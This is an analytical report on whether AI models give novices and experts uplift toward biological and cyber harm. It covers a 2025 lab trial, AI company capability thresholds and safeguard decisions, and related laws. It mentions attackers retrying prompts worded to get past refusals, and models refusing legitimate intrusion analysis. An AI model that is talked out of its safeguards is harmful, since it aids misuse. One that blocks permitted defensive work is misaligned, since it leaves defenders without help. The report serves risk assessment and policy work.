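Written tests isolate one decision at a time, in a problem someone else has defined, and a grader who knows the answer checks the result. In a project, an early mistake can ruin every later step. OpenAI's 2024 rubric accounted for this by giving no credit for later steps in a section once a participant had missed an early one. Most question sets score each answer separately, which makes scattered knowledge look more useful than it would be in practice.

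Physical work adds obstacles that no written test measures. Ho and Berg write that sceptics emphasise manual skill learned through practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think sceptics may somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists don't generally rank it far above other obstacles, and they note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. So these obstacles may stop most novices but do little to stop a trained biologist, who could therefore gain more from a good written answer.

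Desk studies can also underestimate AI's help. A determined person might persist for months instead of two days, and could learn from failures that a short test leaves no time for. Desk studies cannot measure either error. The one large trial that put novices to work in a laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that eight weeks of access to models made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks.

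## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

A good written answer helps in a laboratory only if the person can carry out its instructions. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do real biological work. It published the results in February 2026, and at the time this was the largest public trial of its kind.

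### How the trial worked

The participants came from the Boston area, and most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques, though half were in biological fields. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. After random assignment, 77 could use AI and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including new ones released during the trial. The safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial measured help that an ordinary user might not get. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so the training gave neither group an advantage.

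Three core tasks (cultivation, assembly and production) used low-risk materials to represent the main stages of making a virus from scratch. Participants also had a warm-up task and a measurement task. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

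Active Site registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing whichever measure gives the best result. This matters here because one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body, although the funders had no authority over the design.

The trial was easier than a real project because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and never had to join the tasks into one continuous piece of work. It was also harder, because they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. It is unclear which set of differences matters more.

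### What the two groups achieved

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Cultivation (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The P value for the main result was 0.759, from a one-sided test, which can only detect a benefit from AI. If AI made no difference, about three in four such trials would still produce a result at least as favourable to the AI group. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, though cultivation came close (P = 0.059).

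People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. Of the nine people in the internet group who completed production, five also completed assembly, whereas fewer than two would have if the two successes were unrelated. A few able or persistent people account for much of the success, so the p^n formula for chains of steps underestimates how many people finish. On the cultivation task, a reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success, and access to AI with about 1.8 times.

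### Why so few completions leave a wide range of effects

With only nine completions in total, luck strongly affects the comparison. If the true completion rate were 6% with or without AI, a group of 77 would have between two and eight completions about nine times in ten, so one group could easily have twice as many as the other by chance. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

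The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made completion much less likely or more than twice as likely. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of under 2% to about 17%.

Active Site had expected far more completions. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Success rates for assembly were under 20%, whereas the pilot had suggested 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

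The trial is much more informative about reliability than about uplift. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, which implies a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. The trial rules out the 27% prediction fairly convincingly. In mid-2025, a novice with the best available models and a well-stocked laboratory would probably still have failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

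### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* combines all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so a task with many successes helps to estimate the effect on a task with few. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that people with AI are 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the raw ratio by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little.

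This estimate deserves less weight than the pre-registered result because the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also covers one task rather than a whole project. For all three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. These figures make a fivefold effect, Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk, very unlikely, but they don't rule out a doubling.

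The AI group also got further before failing. The paper divides four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too, so a few good participants can raise the figures for a whole task. In a model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

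The clearest gain was in speed. On the cultivation task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its typical successful participant needed three attempts instead of four. If novices with AI reach the later stages sooner, a longer trial might have shown a larger difference in completions. But the AI group's lead in assembly disappeared at the last step, so early progress did not always lead to completion.

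Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better on the cultivation task, so the problem was not simply that some had neglected the models.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

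One explanation for the weak result is that the models gave good advice and the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 6 November 2026) focuses on a choice in the assembly task that participants could make entirely on a computer. Manual skill could not affect this choice, and a wrong choice made success impossible.

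Sixty people in the AI group requested supplies for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. That made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

But the original count was too generous. Many participants had requested several options and were counted as correct if the right ones were among them. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong selection in their last attempt, including the four already counted as wrong. Another four made the right selection but used the wrong method. This left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

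On these figures, choosing a workable plan was about as large an obstacle as everything that came after it. Only 48% of the 60 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and only 41% of those people succeeded. Completely fixing either problem could at most have roughly doubled the number who succeeded.

The models were responsible for at least some of the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and the original paper also reports that they often recommended the wrong supplies. The novices had little chance of noticing these errors. They could have a finished product analysed within a day, but they couldn't tell from a bad result which earlier decision had caused it.

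The 41% probably overstates how often novices in general would succeed with the right plan. The 29 people who ended up with a workable plan may have been more able or more careful than the others, which would also have helped them at the bench. If the models had given all 60 people the right choice and the other 31 had also succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The total would have been about 18 if those 31 had succeeded half as often, and still 12 if none of them had the skill to finish.

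Classifying people by their last attempt may also exaggerate the role of bad choices. Someone could have started with a workable plan, failed for practical reasons and then switched to a wrong one. The recount would attribute that person's failure to a bad choice.

These figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether AI led to more wrong choices than web searches did. In the internet group, 14 people completed the assembly task, slightly more than with AI, and they faced the same choice. The original paper found that the two groups requested the correct supplies at similar rates, but participants could get credit on that measure by requesting several options. A fair comparison would apply the same recount to both groups' notebooks, to show whether the models led people to choose wrongly more often or merely failed to help.

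### Whether newer models would help more

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written requests, which matters because novices often don't know which details to include. The reanalysis concludes that the models in the trial did not give the help that a current model could have (quoted in Turner 2026, *November 2026 links*). This is good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but the reanalysis compares advice, so it doesn't show how many more novices would finish.

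Newer models are still far from dependable at planning this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), published in October, tests whether models can design routine genetic-engineering work from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, passed 27% of the planning tasks. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 (72%), so its peak capability is well ahead of its reliability.

Many of the failed plans came close but contained an error that an experienced biologist would routinely catch, and missing basic knowledge was rarely the cause. An expert could therefore fix many of these plans, while a novice would probably carry them out as written. *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that experts still need to review such plans. It covers whole designs, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues looked at particular mistakes. Both can be right, because newer models may avoid the errors that caused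 many participants to fail in 2025 and still produce unreliable plans.

Repeating the trial would be the best way to find out, but it takes a long time. METR (2026), in an account of lessons from the trial, reports that setting it up took the full attention of four people for more than a year, and that finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than cost. New models come out faster than that. When the results were published, six months after the trial ended, the models it had used were no longer the best available.

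### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that AI can help novices much with biological weapons point to tacit knowledge. An earlier pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), starts from the same idea, that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. If so, a model could give perfect written answers and most novices still couldn't do the work.

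The argument draws heavily on the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that know-how was hard to pass on even within well-funded state programmes, because it depended on experienced people working together and on good management. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a common example from outside government, had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. These cases show that money and published information are not enough. But there are few of them, poor organisation may explain some of the failures, and none of the people involved had an AI model to consult.

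SecureBio replied to this argument in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a full written procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that some dangerous work may not require it. They therefore consider relying on people's inexperience a poor security strategy.

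Their evidence shows that basic skills are common, but not how quickly a lone novice could acquire them. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. Most of these people had teachers, tested procedures and colleagues to ask when something went wrong. The trial's participants had none of these, so the trial is a better test of how quickly a novice could learn alone.

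Those results support SecureBio's view of the simplest skills. Half of the internet group passed the warm-up task, which tested precise manual work, within about three days, and half of the AI group passed within two. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cultivation, which many experts think depends on tacit knowledge. The paper calls this success rate much higher than anticipated, although the researchers had assumed almost the same rate when planning the trial. The sceptics can point to the low completion rate for the three core tasks, which shows that people can learn individual skills quickly and still fail at most of the work.

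The AI group had its clearest advantage in cultivation and did slightly worse in assembly, where a wrong choice on the computer could ruin everything afterwards. This does not fit the simplest version of the tacit knowledge argument. If a lack of manual skill were the only limit on AI's usefulness, AI should have helped most with mainly computational work. The models gave usable step-by-step guidance for cultivation but made many errors in the analysis that assembly required. Both unreliable advice and a lack of tacit, practical skill held people back.

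The distinction matters for policy because unreliable advice may stop being a barrier sooner than lack of practical skill. Developers can make advice more reliable by releasing a better model, while practical skill still takes time at the bench. Better advice alone would not have been enough for most of the 29 people with a workable plan, since 17 of them failed to complete the assembly task. The reanalysis, as quoted by Turner, argues that if tacit knowledge really is insurmountable, biosecurity work should focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse commercial laboratories, since neither has to overcome a novice's lack of skill.

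### Whether help to experts matters more

Another objection is that the trial studied the wrong people, since weak results for novices offer little reassurance if experts are the main danger. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that novices lack, can ask precise questions and can often recognise a bad answer. Even unreliable advice might be valuable to such a person, as o3's was to Heelan when he searched for software flaws.

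There is some evidence for this. The trial's paper suggests that differences in expertise may explain why its results were so much weaker than recent demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. An expert could also correct near misses like those in *BenchBench-Cloning*. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cites scientists' recent use of AI to produce novel viruses as a reason to strengthen defences now. Producing those viruses was much more advanced than anything the novices attempted. But demonstrations like these have no comparison group, so they show what experts can do with AI but not how much of it depended on AI.

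Direct comparisons between experience levels provide weaker evidence. The larger gain for experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial was inconclusive. In Active Site's trial, participants with more biology experience appeared to benefit less from AI on the cultivation task, although the difference could easily be due to chance. All the participants were also close to being beginners, so the comparison provides little evidence about professionals.

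Experts also have less room to improve on ordinary tasks. If trained people complete a task 80% of the time without AI, even perfect help can raise their success rate by a factor of only 1.25. A useful trial with experts would need to use harder tasks or measure the time AI saves. It would also need enough participants to average out large differences in ability. Active Site has named doctoral students as a possible group for future studies.

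The importance of each group also depends on its size. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt the trial's harmless core tasks, and 66 succeed without AI. If AI makes success 1.32 times as likely, about 21 more will succeed. Now suppose 50 trained biologists attempt the same tasks, and AI raises their success rate from 60% to 80%. That adds only 10 successes, even though each expert gains far more than each novice. With 200 biologists, it would add 40. The risk of misuse therefore depends partly on how many people in each group would try to cause harm, which a laboratory trial cannot measure.

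The objection is correct that the trial cannot rule out serious help to experts, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives more reason to expect AI to help experts than novices. But this is partly because experts can compensate for unreliable models. As models make fewer mistakes, that advantage should shrink, and a novice's chances will depend more on practical skill. Help to novices is therefore still worth measuring, especially since novices greatly outnumber trained biologists.

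## What triggers safeguards under company rules and laws

The laboratory trial took more than a year to set up, but an AI company often has only weeks to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The large developers therefore define capability thresholds in advance, which describe what a model would have to be able to do, or help someone do, to require those safeguards. The companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which began as voluntary and now also help them comply with the law.

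### How companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds of three companies. Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report that lists the wording as of January. The biology thresholds of those two companies come from their 2025 frameworks.

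| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Demonstrated capability |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Demonstrated capability, on many systems in the first case |
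| OpenAI, biology, High | Help people with basic training to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to novices |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no people | Help to experts, or demonstrated capability |
| Anthropic, biology, lower | Significantly help people with, for example, a science degree to obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Help to people with basic training |
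| Anthropic, biology, higher | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Help to a well-funded team |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help, judged by expected harm |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to a stated group, judged by expected harm |

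None of these thresholds specifies a success rate. OpenAI's word "many" excludes a single lucky success, but a model that needed 500 attempts per system would still qualify, as would one that needed two. Of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's table, only Meta uses the word "reliable" in a cyber threshold, without giving a number.

All three companies' biology thresholds depend mainly on the help a model gives a specified kind of user. In principle, measuring that help calls for a trial with people, but trials are slow, so companies often rely on tests of the model alone and on experts' opinions.

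Fixed baselines keep small increases from one model to the next from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic's higher threshold, for example, compares a team using the new model with a team that has only the best AI of 2023. But once a company has passed a threshold with a fixed baseline, it will pass it again with every better model.

Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, though an older version described models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic lists cyber risk tiers in a separate compliance framework, which also considers how novel, persistent and automated an attack would be.

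In both cases below, safeguards were triggered because a capability could not be ruled out. No company's definition mentions this criterion, which is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments.

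Because of this doubt alone, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the definition. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and produced working attacks on both.

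This is good evidence that Astra could do such work, but weaker evidence for the word "many", since the expert assessments covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate for those assessments. Irregular's tests that month found no such success, though an outside tester with a limited budget can easily miss something a developer finds once. The Critical rating therefore seems to have shown what Astra could do at its best, well before anyone could say how reliably it did so, though AISI later said its own results supported the rating.

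The rating also applies to a version of the model that most customers can't use. OpenAI measured the results on the 20 newer flaws with the wider access it gives to approved defenders. When it released Astra on 3 September, it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model at this level needs safeguards even for use inside the company.

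Acting on doubt makes sense when late safeguards do much more harm than unnecessary ones. If a month without needed safeguards does 50 times as much damage as a month with unnecessary ones, a company should act once the chance that the model is dangerous passes about 2%. OpenAI's early announcement gave it more than three weeks to strengthen its defences before it was sure it needed them.

### Anthropic's decisions on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

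Anthropic's lower biology threshold first had a practical effect in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. According to the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that it gave the level of help the threshold describes. Since then the company has treated its leading models as having the capability, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These later findings were expected, since a stronger successor should help at least as much as the model before it.

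The higher threshold has led to closer decisions. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in mid-2026, did not meet it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgments are compatible because the threshold requires a model to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a whole project. Similarly, a model that halves a law firm's research time helps a lot, but the firm may still need a leading barrister to win the case.

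Anthropic had revised the higher threshold shortly before, in May 2026. In the 2025 version of the policy, it covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to that. The company said the new wording followed the threat more closely, which is probably true, since "substantial" help is vague. But a threshold gives outsiders less assurance if the company can rewrite it as its models approach it.

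Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold in September, with some uncertainty, and did the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed about the newest model but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden large improvement in advance.

In 2025, doubt about whether a model had crossed the lower threshold was enough for Anthropic to apply that threshold's safeguards, but in 2026 doubt about the higher threshold was not enough to trigger it. This difference matters less because the two thresholds share a minimum set of protections, which Anthropic has promised to keep whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Crossing the higher threshold would extend these protections to more uses of the model. It would also require Anthropic to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers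 on detecting them.

Anthropic already restricts the model too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### Why testers count the best of many attempts

The Frontier Model Forum describes testing a model before the developer adds safeguards, after it adds them, and as close to release as possible. In the tests without safeguards, developers look for the most the model can do, often using specialist tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic considers keeping the best of several attempts a basic technique, and in 2024 it listed its failure to do this in some tests as one of its shortcomings.

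One reason is early warning. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, five attempts will probably all fail, but a hundred will produce at least one success 63% of the time. If the odds of success then double every month, the model will reach a 50% success rate after about six and a half months. A developer that looked only at typical performance would lose most of that warning time. Claude Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits were a warning of this kind.

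Safeguards can also fail, and attackers can keep trying. When OpenAI tested requests worded to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra and a more than 99% chance from Sol. Another test in the system card uses the same logic, and a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because OpenAI chose difficult requests and tested the models without the public versions' filters and monitoring. An attacker who keeps trying may also lose their account.

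The case for basing safeguards on peak capability is strongest for open-weight models. A company that underestimated a closed model can tighten its filters, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Users can also keep improving that model for years with better tools and cheaper computing. The developer therefore has to consider the best result anyone might later get from it, and would learn little from testing it with safeguards on, because users can remove them.

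### What early alarms cost

Safeguards also hinder lawful users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it wants in the long run, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. Hugging Face had already run into this problem when commercial models refused to help it analyse an intrusion.

A model may also trigger safeguards long before ordinary people can use the capability. Anthropic applied the lower tier of its biology safeguards in May 2025, and in the laboratory trial that summer few novices finished, even with the safety classifiers off. Anthropic's decision was therefore poor evidence of what novices could do at the time. The trial doesn't show the decision was wrong, since it could not rule out a doubling of success and did not test experts.

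A threshold that every new model crosses also does not help identify the dangerous ones. Suppose a company releases ten models, two of which would increase misuse. If all ten cross the threshold, each still has a 20% chance of being one of the two, the same as before the test. A stricter test that flagged the two dangerous models and only two harmless ones would raise the chance to 50% for each flagged model. But a stricter test might miss a dangerous model.

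Multiple levels help distinguish models until one reaches the top level. Astra reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two cyber levels, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only High. But the levels can't separate Astra from a stronger model. Benchmarks have the same limit. Astra scored perfectly on known flaws, so that test can't show whether another model is better.

Ruling out a capability also gets harder. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this was increasingly difficult for its threshold on automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If companies always apply safeguards when in doubt, weaker tests will lead them to do so more often, even when the models have not changed.

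### Proposals to measure risk

The Frontier Model Forum compares four kinds of threshold. One is based on the computing power used in training, which developers can easily measure, but more computing doesn't always bring more danger. Risk thresholds are based directly on the likelihood and severity of harm, but nobody can estimate these well. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and most companies use them for cyber risks. Meta instead starts from outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, and asks how much a model contributes to them.

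The Forum recommends that companies combine several kinds of evidence, because no single test is likely to be conclusive. It also admits that companies have not agreed on what "significant" help means, that most of their thresholds do not cover highly skilled attackers, and that it is unclear how to compare slight help to thousands of novices with great help to one capable group. The Forum represents the companies that write the thresholds, and its approach leaves them a lot of discretion.

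CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* proposes a more specific list. An evaluator would first name the harmful outcome, the person or group attempting it, and what they already have. The evaluator would then identify which obstacle the model weakens and how this changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment, or the expertise required. The evaluation would also record what people still have to do, which physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

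This list would capture changes that a capability threshold misses. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved AISI's hardest range in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. OpenAI's Critical level is the same for both models, but the CSIS list would include the large gain in speed. CSIS doesn't say how to weigh such changes against each other or how large they must be before a company should act.

Jackson and colleagues offer a way to combine them. They criticise companies for relying on capability tests and for using thresholds with little connection to specific threats. They want numerical thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities feeding into it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others.

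In the phishing example, AI may make deceptive messages more convincing, tailor them to the recipient, automate the systems behind a campaign and increase the number of messages. Defenders can also use AI to block these messages. The network links such factors to an estimate of harm.

A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 currently falls for a scam, and there is a 40% chance that a new model would double that rate. The expected rate is then 1.4 per 1,000. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with this effect would pass, as would 30% of models without it. The chance that the model doubles the rate rises to 67%, and the expected rate rises to 1.67 per 1,000. If a new filter stops half of all the messages, the expected rate falls to 0.83 per 1,000, which is lower than before the model existed. In this example, the filter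 changes the expected rate more than the test result does, but a capability threshold would take only the test result into account.

The weakness is that few of the probabilities can be measured directly, so experts have to guess many of them, and a precise result can hide this. Even recorded cases are open to dispute. Jackson and colleagues describe the lone extortionist of 2025 as having limited technical skills, but Anthropic's head of threat intelligence considered the same person sophisticated. A network based on the first description would produce a much higher estimate of how much AI helps novices than one based on the second.

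### What the laws require

No law in California, New York or the EU requires safeguards to begin at a specific success rate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model reaches one.

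The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident can involve expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count, which works something like a baseline for uplift. But the law lets each company decide what evidence shows such a risk. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the legal definition to separate compliance documents.

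California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives the published thresholds some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. It would be easier to show that a company broke a promise to act at a 10% success rate than a promise to act on "significant" help, because the company could dispute what "significant" means.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the same approach. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban. Large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports can show that safeguards came too late, but they don't determine when safeguards should start.

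The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as its number of users, so wide use can matter as well as capability.

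A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm, which brings the EU closest to a risk threshold. Their tests should match the effort realistic attackers would put into getting results from a model. They must also define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. A company whose newest model has reached its top cyber level would therefore have to add a higher one.
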